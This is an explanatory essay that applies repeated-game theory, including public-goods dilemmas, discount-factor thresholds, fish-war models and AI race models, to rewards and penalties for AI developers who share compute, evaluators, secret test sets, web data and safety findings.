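# Rewards and penalties for AI developers who share compute, data or testing: what repeated commons games predict

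## The commons problem and the resources AI developers share

A commons problem arises when several parties use or supply the same resource, and each does better by taking more, or giving less, than would be best for the group. Fishing grounds and irrigation canals are the textbook cases. The companies and laboratories that train AI models (developers, for short) face the same problem with time on a shared computing cluster, outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities, the tests themselves, text from the open web, and findings about how to make models safe. A regulator or cluster operator could reward developers for sharing these resources properly, or penalise them when they don't. Game theorists have studied the effects of such rewards and penalties for decades, mostly in simple games that the same players play repeatedly.

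There is demand for schemes of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert opinion, argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. It also calls for competitors to share information where safety requires it.

### Two kinds of shared resource, and one example

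The problems that users of a resource can face depend on whether one party's use leaves less for the others and on how hard it is to keep a party out. A *public good* is open to everyone, whether or not they helped supply it, and using it doesn't reduce it. One example is a published method for catching deceptive models, which nobody can use up but perhaps nobody will pay to produce. A *common-pool resource*, such as fish or groundwater, is also hard to close off, but one party's use leaves less for the others, and the usual problem is that people take too much. In both cases, a *free-rider* is a party that benefits without helping to supply the resource or limiting its own use.

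Suppose five developers maintain a shared suite of tests that each runs on its own models. Each quarter, every developer can contribute one unit of work or none. Each unit of work creates 2.5 units of value, split equally because all five use the same suite, so each developer gets 0.5. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back only 0.5 from its own work, so a developer that considers only its own gain that quarter contributes nothing. But if all five contribute, each gives up 1, receives 2.5 and ends up 1.5 ahead.

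| How many of the other four contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

A developer gets 0.5 more by free-riding in every row, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do. But if all five free-ride, each gets nothing, when each could have had 1.5 if all had contributed. This dilemma exists for any multiplier between 1 and 5. Below 1, the work isn't worth doing, and above 5, a developer's own share of the value exceeds what it puts in, so it contributes without prompting.

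The same arithmetic applies to overuse, with the signs reversed. Suppose a developer takes an extra block of cluster time that is worth 1 to it, and the five developers lose 2.5 in total from the resulting delays, again spread equally. The developer gains 1 and loses only 0.5, so it goes ahead, even though the group ends up 1.5 worse off.

The example so far covers a single round. In a *repeated game*, the same parties face the same kind of choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before. That may change the answer without outside help. A developer that gains an extra 0.5 this quarter could lose 1.5 in every later quarter if the other four respond by giving up on the suite.

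When the threat of losing the others' cooperation is too weak, a body outside the game, such as a regulator or the operator of a cluster, can add a reward or penalty, called an *institutional incentive*. Here, a fine of 0.6 on each free-rider would be enough. If the other four contributed, a developer would then get 1.4 from free-riding and 1.5 from contributing. A reward of 0.6 for each contributor would also make contributing the better choice. (Both figures are based on the assumption that the institution can see who contributed and acts every time.) Developers could also use *peer incentives*, giving up some of their own payoff to reward or punish one another. This arrangement is vulnerable to the *second-order free-rider*, a developer that contributes its own unit of work but leaves enforcement to others.

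### Hardin's coercion and Ostrom's self-government

The ecologist Hardin (1968) made the best-known argument for compulsion in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, but all the herders share the damage from extra grazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin rejected appeals to conscience because he thought they favour the selfish over the scrupulous. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Retellings often leave out the second half of that phrase, but Hardin wanted coercion that the people affected had agreed to. One of his examples was bank robbery. A robber treats the bank as a commons, and society forbids the robbery instead of asking the robber to be more responsible.

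Hardin's pasture is open to anyone and has no rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems seldom look like that, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) recounts in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. A limited group of users typically runs them under its own rules, and some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features that the long-lived arrangements tend to share, two of which concern enforcement. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and the monitors either are users or answer to them. Sanctions are graduated, so a first or minor offence brings a smaller penalty than a repeated or serious one.

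To test the list, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 77 cases from 91 studies, recording which features were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Communities succeeded in 32 of 42 cases with monitors and 3 of 21 without. The gap was wider for monitors who were users or answered to them (27 of 28 cases with this feature, 2 of 10 without) and narrower for graduated sanctions (13 of 20 with, 4 of 16 without).

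These are correlations among cases that researchers chose to write up, and fewer than half of the 77 had enough information to judge the sanctions. Causation can also run the other way. In a study of 95 forest communities in India that Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers suspected that villagers hire guards when the forest is already in poor shape. Some critics doubt that sanctions are needed at all where social ties are strong. One of them, Cleaver, described water users in Zimbabwe who would rather spend a long time reaching consensus than penalise anyone.

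There is better evidence on monitoring. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports randomised trials in six countries that introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Use of the shared forest or water fell, and users knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it, though all these effects were modest. Governments and non-governmental organisations had started the monitoring, which is encouraging for anyone introducing a scheme from outside. Purohit's policy brief of the same title adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most acute. It also reports that far fewer communities kept the monitoring going in Brazil, where the local partners had a weaker presence and some of the measuring equipment proved unusable. The trials lasted about a year.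 The programme they shared trained and paid monitors and passed on their findings, but it included no fines, so we can learn little from it about penalties.

Ostrom's evidence is therefore a weaker argument against outside institutions than people sometimes claim. Her successful communities punished rule-breakers, and an outside body can get monitoring started. Her main disagreement with Hardin is over whether the users can write and enforce the rules themselves. A cluster operator whose board the developers appoint would be much closer to Ostrom's cases than a regulator would, even if both charged the same fine.

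### What the developers share

The resources differ more than the common label suggests.

| Resource | What use takes away | Does it renew? | Who can be shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute time on a shared cluster | Hours that others are waiting for | Yes, every hour | Anyone to whom the operator refuses access |
| Evaluators' time | Hours of scarce experts | Yes, every working day | Any developer the evaluators turn down |
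| Secret test set | Its secrecy, once questions leak | No, someone must write new questions | All developers before a leak, none after it |
| Web data | Nothing directly, but owners may withdraw it | Partly: new text appears, but withdrawn text returns only if its owners agree | Developers the owners refuse, though old copies remain |
| Safety findings | Nothing | Not needed | No one, after publication |

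Compute is a poor match for a common pasture, although it is the resource people most readily compare to one. Garrido-Merchán ranks it as the resource where one party's use most clearly excludes another's, but adds, following earlier work on compute governance, that it is easy to detect, measure and deny. A common-pool resource must be hard to deny to users, so compute meets only half of the definition. It behaves like a common-pool resource only among developers whom an operator has already let in. Even then, crowding a cluster today doesn't reduce the hours available tomorrow, so a model in which overuse destroys the stock will exaggerate the danger. Evaluators' time works in much the same way, except that training another expert takes longer than adding another machine.

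A secret test set is closer to the tragedy that Hardin had in mind. It is valuable because no model has seen the questions. Once they get into training data, the test is contaminated, meaning that a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A developer that trains on leaked questions raises its own score and spoils the measurement for all five. The damage is permanent, and in that respect worse than overfishing, since fish stocks can recover if people leave them alone.

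Web data is an unusual case because copying a page leaves it available for others to copy. The supply shrinks when rights-holders restrict access. Garrido-Merchán reports that high-quality, openly licensed data is becoming scarcer as they limit its reuse for AI training. If rights-holders tighten their terms in response to the most aggressive developers, careful developers lose access too. Any scheme that deals only with developers leaves out the rights-holders, who decide whether the resource shrinks.

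Garrido-Merchán would call nearly everything in the table a commons, because someone has to document, host and maintain even the resources that copying does not diminish. That is fair, but it is true of almost anything that needs upkeep. The right incentive depends on whether a shortage comes from developers taking too much or contributing too little, and with upkeep they contribute too little.

Safety findings are the clearest case of developers contributing too little. The analysis in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that developers will do too little exploratory safety research, because it is expensive at the outset and much of the benefit goes to others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), an earlier proposal, applies the same reasoning to training data that makes models safer, but notes that whether a developer that collects such data falls behind depends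 on how customers respond to safety, which was uncertain. In the test-suite example, if each unit of work also brought its contributor 0.6 in extra sales, contributing would return 1.1 for a cost of 1, and there would be no free-riding problem.

The example also leaves out harm to people outside the companies, which is another reason to expect a shortfall. In discussing market failure, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses on harms of this kind that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The multiplier of 2.5 counts only what the tests are worth to the five developers, so they could cooperate perfectly and still do less safety work than the public would want. Similarly, the models define *social welfare* as the players' total payoff minus what the incentives cost, which excludes the public's losses if the public isn't one of the players.

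### Do results from simple games transfer?

Most of the theory assumes a great many identical players with two choices each. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a model that combines repeated play, institutional incentives and a resource that can run down. Its population is infinite, and players meet in random pairs, where each either cooperates or defects (free-rides). Mandal and colleagues argue that the peculiarities of small groups begin to fade at about six players, and that the infinite model is a very good estimate for a few tens. Five developers fall just short of even the lower figure. The argument also concerns the effects of random matching, and doesn't cover a player so large that its own behaviour changes the resource.

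A fine that deters free-riding among equal developers can fail when they are unequal. In the test suite example, if one developer runs far more models than the rest, it might receive 1.2 of the 2.5 that each unit creates, while the other four get 0.325 each. The large developer would then contribute out of self-interest, without any fine. Each small developer would gain 0.675 by free-riding, up from 0.5, so the fine of 0.6 that worked for five equals would no longer deter it. The laboratory study *Playing nice in the sandbox* concludes by recommending that the management of a common-pool resource fit the level and type of inequality among its users, but warns against basing policy on laboratory results alone.

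Real developers also have more than two choices. They could contribute half a unit, contribute a full unit of worthless tests, or leave the arrangement. They are also competing with each other. When four developers contribute and one does not, the free-rider ends the quarter with 2 and each of the others with 1. A developer that cares only about its own total gains 0.5 by free-riding, but one that cares about its lead over the others gains a lead of 1. A fine large enough to deter the first developer may therefore be too small to deter the second.

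## Checking whether repeated dealings are enough without rewards or penalties

An institution costs money to run, so a designer should first check whether developers would cooperate without one. They may cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a free-rider then risks losing the others' cooperation. *Conditional cooperation* means cooperating when others have done so and stopping when they have not. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

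### How patient developers must be

The threat only works on a developer that cares about later quarters. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff two quarters away is worth 0.81. Interest lowers δ, and so does the chance that the arrangement will end. A developer whose capital costs 10% a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.98. If it also sees a one-in-ten chance each quarter that the arrangement will end for unrelated reasons, its discount factor drops to about 0.88.

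Suppose all five developers contribute, and each will stop for good as soon as anyone free-rides (game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger). A developer that keeps contributing gets 1.5 every quarter, which is worth 1.5 + 1.5δ + 1.5δ² + …, or 1.5/(1 − δ). A developer that free-rides gets 2 this quarter and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when

1.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.25.

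The threat is credible because a developer that kept contributing after all the others had stopped would lose 0.5 a quarter.

This is one case of the *folk theorem*, which says roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself with everyone else against it. A developer in the example can guarantee itself 0 by never contributing, so a payoff of 1.5 each meets this condition.

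The theorem doesn't guarantee full cooperation, because many worse outcomes are also possible. If every developer expects the others to free-ride, they will all free-ride forever, however patient they are. Four developers could also keep contributing while the fifth free-rides, with the four getting 1 each and the free-rider 2. If the arrangement collapsed whenever one of the four quit, a quitter would get 1.5 once and then nothing, so each of the four would stay as long as δ was at least 0.33. To reach full cooperation, developers need to agree in advance on what each of them owes and what counts as a breach.

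A threshold of 0.25 looks very easy to meet. Ignoring interest, a developer would fall below it only if it expected more than a three-in-four chance of collapse every quarter. Adding developers doesn't raise the threshold much. With n developers and a multiplier of r, it is (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), so with the multiplier still at 2.5, ten developers would need 0.33, and the threshold would never exceed 0.4 however many joined.

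Inequality does more damage. Suppose one large developer receives 1.2 from each unit of work and the four small ones receive 0.325 each. The large developer contributes out of self-interest, so it can't credibly threaten to stop. A small developer gets 0.625 a quarter when all five contribute. If it free-rides, it gets 1.3 at once, and after the other small developers have withdrawn it still gets 0.325 a quarter from the large developer's work. Its threshold is therefore 0.69. A designer has to check whether each developer could credibly threaten to withdraw, because those that gain the most from the shared resource are the least able to do so.

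### Late discovery

The calculation also assumes that everyone notices free-riding immediately. If the other four take four quarters to notice, the free-rider collects 2 in each of those quarters before it loses anything. Contributing is then better only when 1.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 2(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ⁴ ≥ 0.25, or δ ≥ 0.71. The same reasoning works for other delays.

| Quarters of free-riding before the others react | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
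|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.89 |

A developer with the factor of 0.88 from earlier would still contribute if discovery took two years, but not if it took three. For the small developers in the unequal group, even a one-year delay raises the threshold to 0.91, which is too high. Delays of this length are plausible for test suites, because a developer can hand in tests that look fine but turn out to be useless when someone finally relies on them. A record of who contributed what, checked every quarter, would help a lot even without fines.

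### A known last round

Suppose the five developers sign up for exactly eight quarters. In the eighth, they all free-ride because they have no future cooperation to lose. They all expect this, so cooperating in the seventh quarter can't secure cooperation in the eighth, and they free-ride in the seventh too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first. FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment*, which deals with shared natural resources, applies this backward reasoning to a dilemma repeated any finite number of times. As long as everyone knows the end date, neither patience nor a longer contract helps.

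People tend to cooperate more than backward reasoning predicts. CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, part of an economics textbook, describes an experiment in which groups in 16 cities played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had $20 a round, and every dollar contributed paid $0.40 to each member of the group. The cities' average contributions ranged from $8 to $14 in the first round and from $1 to $9 in the last. Self-interested players reasoning backwards from the last round would have given nothing from the start. The textbook attributes the decline to people who gave generously at first, then cut back when they saw others giving less. A fixed term may therefore leave room for some cooperation, but companies may well be less generous than volunteers in a laboratory.

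An agreement is safer without an end date that everyone knows. If it continues each quarter with some probability, developers have no last round to reason back from, and the chance of ending becomes part of δ. Developers can create an end date unintentionally by relying on a fixed-term grant or a cluster with an announced retirement date, or by competing for a prize that ends the game, such as a lead so large that the winner no longer needs the others.

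### Punishment set off by bad luck

Sometimes players can't be sure whether anyone cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that hold back output to keep the price high. The firms can all see the market price but not each other's output, so when the price is low, they can't tell whether someone overproduced or demand was weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume holding back output.

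No firm in the model ever cheats. The price falls below the trigger only when demand is weak, and the firms know this because each can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce. They still punish each other with a price war, because if they let a low price pass, overproducing would become profitable and the cartel would collapse. In Green and Porter's numerical illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

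The five developers would face the same problem if they could see only how well the test suite performed overall. Suppose its performance is disappointing in one quarter out of ten when everyone contributes and in five out of ten when one developer free-rides, and the developers agree to suspend all work for one quarter after any disappointing result. At δ = 0.95, a developer that free-rides gains 0.5 immediately but loses 0.52 in expected future payoffs, so the agreement barely holds. Even when everyone contributes, suspensions take up an average of one quarter in eleven.

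If the results are less informative, so that free-riding raises the chance of a disappointing result only to three in ten, suspending work for one or two quarters no longer deters free-riding. The suspension has to last three quarters, which puts the suite out of action 23% of the time.

Economists had usually taken price wars as evidence that a cartel was failing, but in this model price wars hold the cartel together. A quarter in which developers stop sharing tests could likewise be part of a working arrangement, so it would not by itself show that the scheme was failing.

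Punishing everyone is still a wasteful way to sustain cooperation, and developers may have a better option. The firms in the model do this because they can't isolate a suspect. A cluster operator can usually see which account used the machines, and could suspend that account alone. The model also assumes a stable industry whose firms know each other's costs. AI development doesn't fit that description well, so developers would probably find it harder than railways did to agree on what should trigger punishment.

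### When the resource is a stock

In the examples so far, a bad quarter does no lasting damage to the shared resource, but a bad season leaves a fish stock smaller. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two parties fishing the same stock, and *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2012) gives the solution for any number of parties.

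All the fishers take their catch at the same time, and whatever is left, y, grows to y^α by the next period. The growth exponent α is 0.5, so an unfished stock settles at 1, and a remainder of 0.25 grows back to 0.5. The value of a catch to a fisher is the logarithm of its size, so doubling a small catch adds as much value as doubling a large one. The discount factor is 0.9.

Each fisher weighs catching another fish today against what that fish would add to their own later catches. The two balance when the stock left in the water is αδ/(1 − αδ) times the fisher's own catch. Here αδ is 0.45, so the ratio is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A joint manager counts everyone's catch, and so takes 55% of the stock and leaves 45%. Two rivals each count only their own catch. For every 1 part that each of them takes, 0.82 parts remain in total, so together they take 2/2.82 of the stock, or 71%. Five rivals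 take 5/5.82, or 86%.

| Who decides | Share of the stock taken each period | Stock in the long run | Total catch per period in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint manager | 55% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Two rivals | 71% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Five rivals | 86% | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The five rivals take a much larger share and end up with half as many fish. That is a heavy loss for patient players who have full information and will meet forever, though it falls short of a *complete tragedy*, in which the players exhaust the resource. Random good and bad seasons don't change the shares in this model. In Antoniadou and colleagues' more general version, greater risk can worsen or reduce the overuse.

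Repetition fails here because, in Levhari and Mirman's model, each fisher's catch depends on how many fish there are and not on what anyone did before. The other fishers therefore don't reward a fisher for holding back or punish it for taking too much. Holding back only leaves a larger stock for the next period, and the fisher's four rivals take 69% of that stock.

*Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) lets the same fishers respond to each other's past harvests. They can agree to hold back and threaten to return to the memoryless harvest if anyone breaks the agreement. With the numbers above, a fisher who cheated would take 31% of the stock in one period instead of the agreed 11%, and from then on all five would go back to taking 86% between them. That threat is enough to sustain the joint manager's harvest whenever δ is above about 0.6. At δ = 0.9, the five fishers together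 take 55% of the stock if they respond to each other's record and 86% if they don't.

Cave also asks whether an agreement would survive renegotiation. After someone cheats, everybody would do better by forgiving the offence and starting again than by carrying out the punishment. The threat of punishment won't deter a potential cheat who expects to be forgiven. The five developers have this problem too, since each innocent developer loses 1.5 a quarter while the test suite is closed. The threat would be more believable if the agreement set the length of a suspension in advance and made it hard to waive.

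People may find it harder to base their choices on past play than the theory suggests. Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, found that people struggled to cooperate in a laboratory version of this kind of game. Even when they had a lot to gain from cooperating, the most common behaviour fitted strategies that ignore history, although these strategies became less popular as the gains grew. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* reports more cooperation in a different set of experiments. Most subjects responded to past play and reached the efficient outcome when each player's choices strongly affected both the others' current payoffs and the future state of the game. Removing either effect made people more likely to respond only to the current state.

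Publishing the condition of a shared resource therefore isn't enough for developers. They could all know exactly how many test questions remain secret, or how much web data remains open, and still not know whose conduct to respond to.

### Why small groups of fishers still fail

A threshold of 0.6 is also on the optimistic side, because the stock in that model recovers quickly and a large extra catch is worth progressively less to the cheat. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, used a slower-growing stock and fishers who care about profit. In that model, the others discover cheating after one period and then fish the stock down until it is no longer worth fishing, every period from then on. The threat works as long as the number of fishers is below

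δ/(1 − δ) × (profit lost per period after a collapse ÷ profit from one raid on the stock).

The cheat keeps the whole profit from the raid, while all the fishers share the later loss, so each additional fisher makes cheating more tempting. For a stock that is cheap to fish and grows by at most 20% a period, cooperation can survive among at most 2 fishers at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Raising the maximum growth rate to 50% roughly doubles these limits. The punishment needn't last forever, but it must be very long when the number of fishers is near the limit.

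These numbers assume that all fishers have equal costs. A fisher with lower costs can keep fishing profitably after the stock has become too thin for the others, so it has less to fear from a collapse. Hannesson finds that even a modest cost advantage cuts the largest group that can sustain cooperation to little more than two, at every discount factor tested.

Five developers would be too many in several of these cases, and their costs are certainly not equal. The speed of recovery also matters. A developer that takes too much cluster time gains a few hours, and the others can respond the next day. But a developer can train on every question in a secret test set at once, leaving the others nothing to withhold except their help with the next set. If they have nothing else of value to offer or refuse, repeated dealings protect the test set very little.

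### When misuse makes the next round worse

A resource that deteriorates can also make cooperation easier. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) studied games in which the players' choices help determine whether they play a more or a less valuable version next. Such games are called stochastic even if they involve no chance. In one example, four players can each contribute 1 to a public good. Contributions are multiplied by 1.6 if everyone contributed in the previous round and by 1.2 if anyone did not.

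Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy those doing better than themselves, and whose strategies depend on the current game and the previous round. Cooperation didn't take hold when the multiplier stayed at 1.6 in every round, or when it stayed at 1.2. The population came to cooperate almost fully when the players' conduct moved them between the two multipliers. In this setting, a free-rider loses both because the others may stop cooperating with it and because everyone moves to the game with the lower multiplier.

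The two-player version shows how this works. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b₁ in the good game or b₂ in the poor one. Both players use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which means that they cooperate if both made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise. Now one of them defects once:

| Round | Payoff from always cooperating | Payoff after defecting once |
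|---|---|---|
| 1 | b₁ − c | b₁ |
| 2 | b₁ − c | 0 (both defect) |
| 3 | b₁ − c | b₂ − c (both cooperate, in the poor game) |
| 4 onwards | b₁ − c | b₁ − c |

Adding up the columns shows that a player gains nothing by defecting if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. If the players were always in the good game, the condition would be b₁ ≥ 2c. With c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2, cooperation fails if the players are always in the good game (1.8 is less than 2) but is stable if defection leads to the poor one (2.4 is more than 2).

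Cooperation also depends on how soon defection reduces the value of the public good. In a version with four players and five possible multipliers, the cooperation rate was 0.90 when partial defection reduced that value immediately, 0.77 when the reduction was gradual, 0.68 when it was delayed, and only 0.15 when the multiplier stayed high whatever the players did. People seem to notice this kind of feedback. Vespa and Wilson found in *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games* that laboratory subjects readily took into account whether their current choices would affect the game they played later.

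Deterioration helps here, though it didn't save the fishery, because these players also respond to each other's previous choices. Hilbe and colleagues found that neither repetition alone nor a changing environment alone produced similar cooperation. Cooperation also depends on how players can return to the better game. The researchers tried all eight rules by which the number of cooperators in a two-player game could decide the next game. Cooperation emerged under only two of them, both of which lead to the good game after joint cooperation and to the poor game after joint defection.

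A cluster operator could copy this design by shrinking the shared pool after a quarter with any misuse and restoring it after one without. The operator wouldn't need to know who was responsible, but the cut would have to come quickly and shouldn't lapse automatically. The design would work less well for leaked test questions, because good behaviour can't make them secret again.

In nearly all the simulations, the players are also patient, and future payoffs count as much to them as present ones. A developer that expects to leave the shared cluster next year has little reason to care what state the pool will be in by then. In these simulations, players also learn by copying successful members of a large population, but five developers have few others to copy.

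## Checking whether the race to build AI outweighs the shared resource

In the test-suite example, a developer with a discount factor of 0.88 that free-rides gains 0.5 this quarter and loses future cooperation worth 11. Now suppose that the first developer to reach some milestone in AI wins a prize worth 1,000, and that a developer can raise its chance of winning by two percentage points if it puts the quarter's test work into its own models instead. Free-riding then gains it another 20 on average. The other four can still close the suite in response, but the free-rider loses only 11 from that, and they can't take away its head start.

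A race can also shorten the time over which developers benefit from cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game played once, which weakens the reasons to cooperate. A designer of rewards and penalties therefore needs to know how much the shared resource matters to developers compared with the race.

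### A model of the race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either works safely, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or works unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. The two share a market income of b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that has always worked unsafely faces a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

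In Han and colleagues' main example, B is 10,000, W is 100 and b is 4. The prize is therefore worth 100 for each round of a safe race, and the market income hardly matters. Ignoring that income and the cost of safe work, and counting half the prize spread over W rounds as 1 unit, the payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

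An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, which doubles its payoff. It also finishes s times faster, which multiplies its payoff per round by s, but it keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p.

Both developers are better off working safely than both working unsafely when 1 > s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s. Whether they will do so depends on how they choose. Han and colleagues assume a large population whose members tend to copy those who earn more. Safe work is favoured in such a population if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

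1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the pair and also spreads. Above 78%, the same is true of safe work. Between the limits, developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads.

| Speed of unsafe work (safe = 1) | Range of disaster risk in which private and joint interest conflict |
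|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% to 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% to 78% |
| 2 | 50% to 83% |
| 3 | 67% to 89% |

The table suggests that reducing how much safety work slows developers won't be enough to end the conflict, because even a slightly faster developer takes the whole prize. Making safe work almost as fast as unsafe work lowers the upper limit only to 67%.

The lower limit shouldn't be read as an acceptable level of risk. It depends on counting payoffs per round, which makes a prize more valuable if it comes sooner. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, joint safety would be better for them at any risk above zero. The model also counts only the developers' own losses, and including harm to the public would make safe work worthwhile at lower risks.

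The upper limit depends on imitation. Two developers that instead work out their best replies could both stay safe at risks above 67%, where 1 exceeds 2s(1 − p), if each was confident that the other would stay safe. But a developer that expects its rival to be unsafe always does better by being unsafe too, because a developer that comes second gets nothing.

### Why copying a rival's last move doesn't help

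Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in ordinary repeated dilemmas, but when Han and colleagues added a developer that plays it, the range of conflict stayed the same.

Suppose such a developer meets one that is always unsafe, with s = 1.5. After one round, it has moved 1 step and its rival 1.5. Both then move 1.5 steps per round, so the rival stays half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Retaliation reduces the rival's share of the market income, but the two developers split only 4 per round, compared with a prize of 10,000.

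Reciprocity does better in a different kind of race. In January 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms with preferences like these. Two firms advance a technology, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has already built.

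Each firm compares the growth in profit from continuing with the risk of disaster. If continuing raises its profit by 30% a year and the risk of disaster is 10% a year, it continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, as long as its rival also stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

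This result depends on fast detection. When news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms can rationally race until disaster strikes. When detection is fast enough to rule that out, each firm would still like the other to stop first, so both stop somewhat too late. Trust also matters. If the firms suspect strongly enough that their rival would never stop, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop.

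The two models differ in who suffers from a disaster and in how much a small lead is worth. Developers can gain from a monitored pause if they fear a shared disaster more than coming second, but if they mainly fear coming second, they will only learn from monitoring that they have lost.

### Incentives that act on speed or on the prize

A fine on a developer's current income is unlikely to change much when the prize is so large. Han and colleagues found that their results held even when unsafe developers risked being caught and losing their whole payoff for the round, so they studied peer incentives that change how fast developers move. A punisher works safely and slows a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by refusing to collaborate with it. A rewarder works safely and speeds up safe rivals, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. Both punishers and rewarders slow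 themselves down by doing this.

Punishment can work even when it slows both developers by the same amount, whereas in ordinary dilemmas it generally has to harm the punisher much less than the target. If it stops the unsafe developer completely, neither finishes, and safe work becomes the favoured choice throughout the range from 33% to 78%. If it cuts the unsafe developer's speed by three quarters, the upper limit falls from 78% to about 56%. But a punisher that stops the unsafe developer also stops its own project, and it is hard to believe that a company would do that to enforce a safety norm.

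Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. When a reward speeds up the recipient by 3 steps a round and slows the giver by 1.5, rewarders can compete with unsafe developers at risks above 44%. They remain rare, though, because developers that work safely and accept rewards without giving any do better. In this model, the success of these second-order free-riders also keeps safe work common. Within the range of conflict, punishment reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, except when rewards greatly slowed the giver and greatly sped up the recipient.

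The problem with punishment appears below 33%. If punishment barely reduces the punisher's payoff but greatly reduces the target's, safe work spreads even where both developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and rewards didn't cause it. They suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is and penalties when the risk is clearly high. That advice seems reasonable when the harm falls on the developers. If outsiders could be hurt, some of what counts as over-regulation in the model would be worth having.

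A regulator or cluster operator isn't in the race, so it can slow a developer without slowing itself. With s = 1.5 and W = 100, an unsafe developer whose speed was cut to 0.9 after the first round would need about 110 rounds to finish, compared with 100 for a safe rival. Withholding compute could slow a developer this much, but a modest fine probably would not. However, penalties this severe and easy to impose also lead to over-regulation.

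Another option is to make winning less valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competition can push firms to deploy AI even when they expect to end up worse off, and that making the winner share enough of its prize would remove this pressure. It also argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment. Sharing the prize has a large effect in Han and colleagues' model too. With s = 1.5, giving the loser a quarter of any prize that survives would lower the upper limit from 78% to 67%. An equal split would lower it to 33% and remove the conflict.

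A regulator that rewarded good conduct with extra computing time or other resources could make the AI race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. Spreading a fixed total over more firms shifts the balance towards speed.

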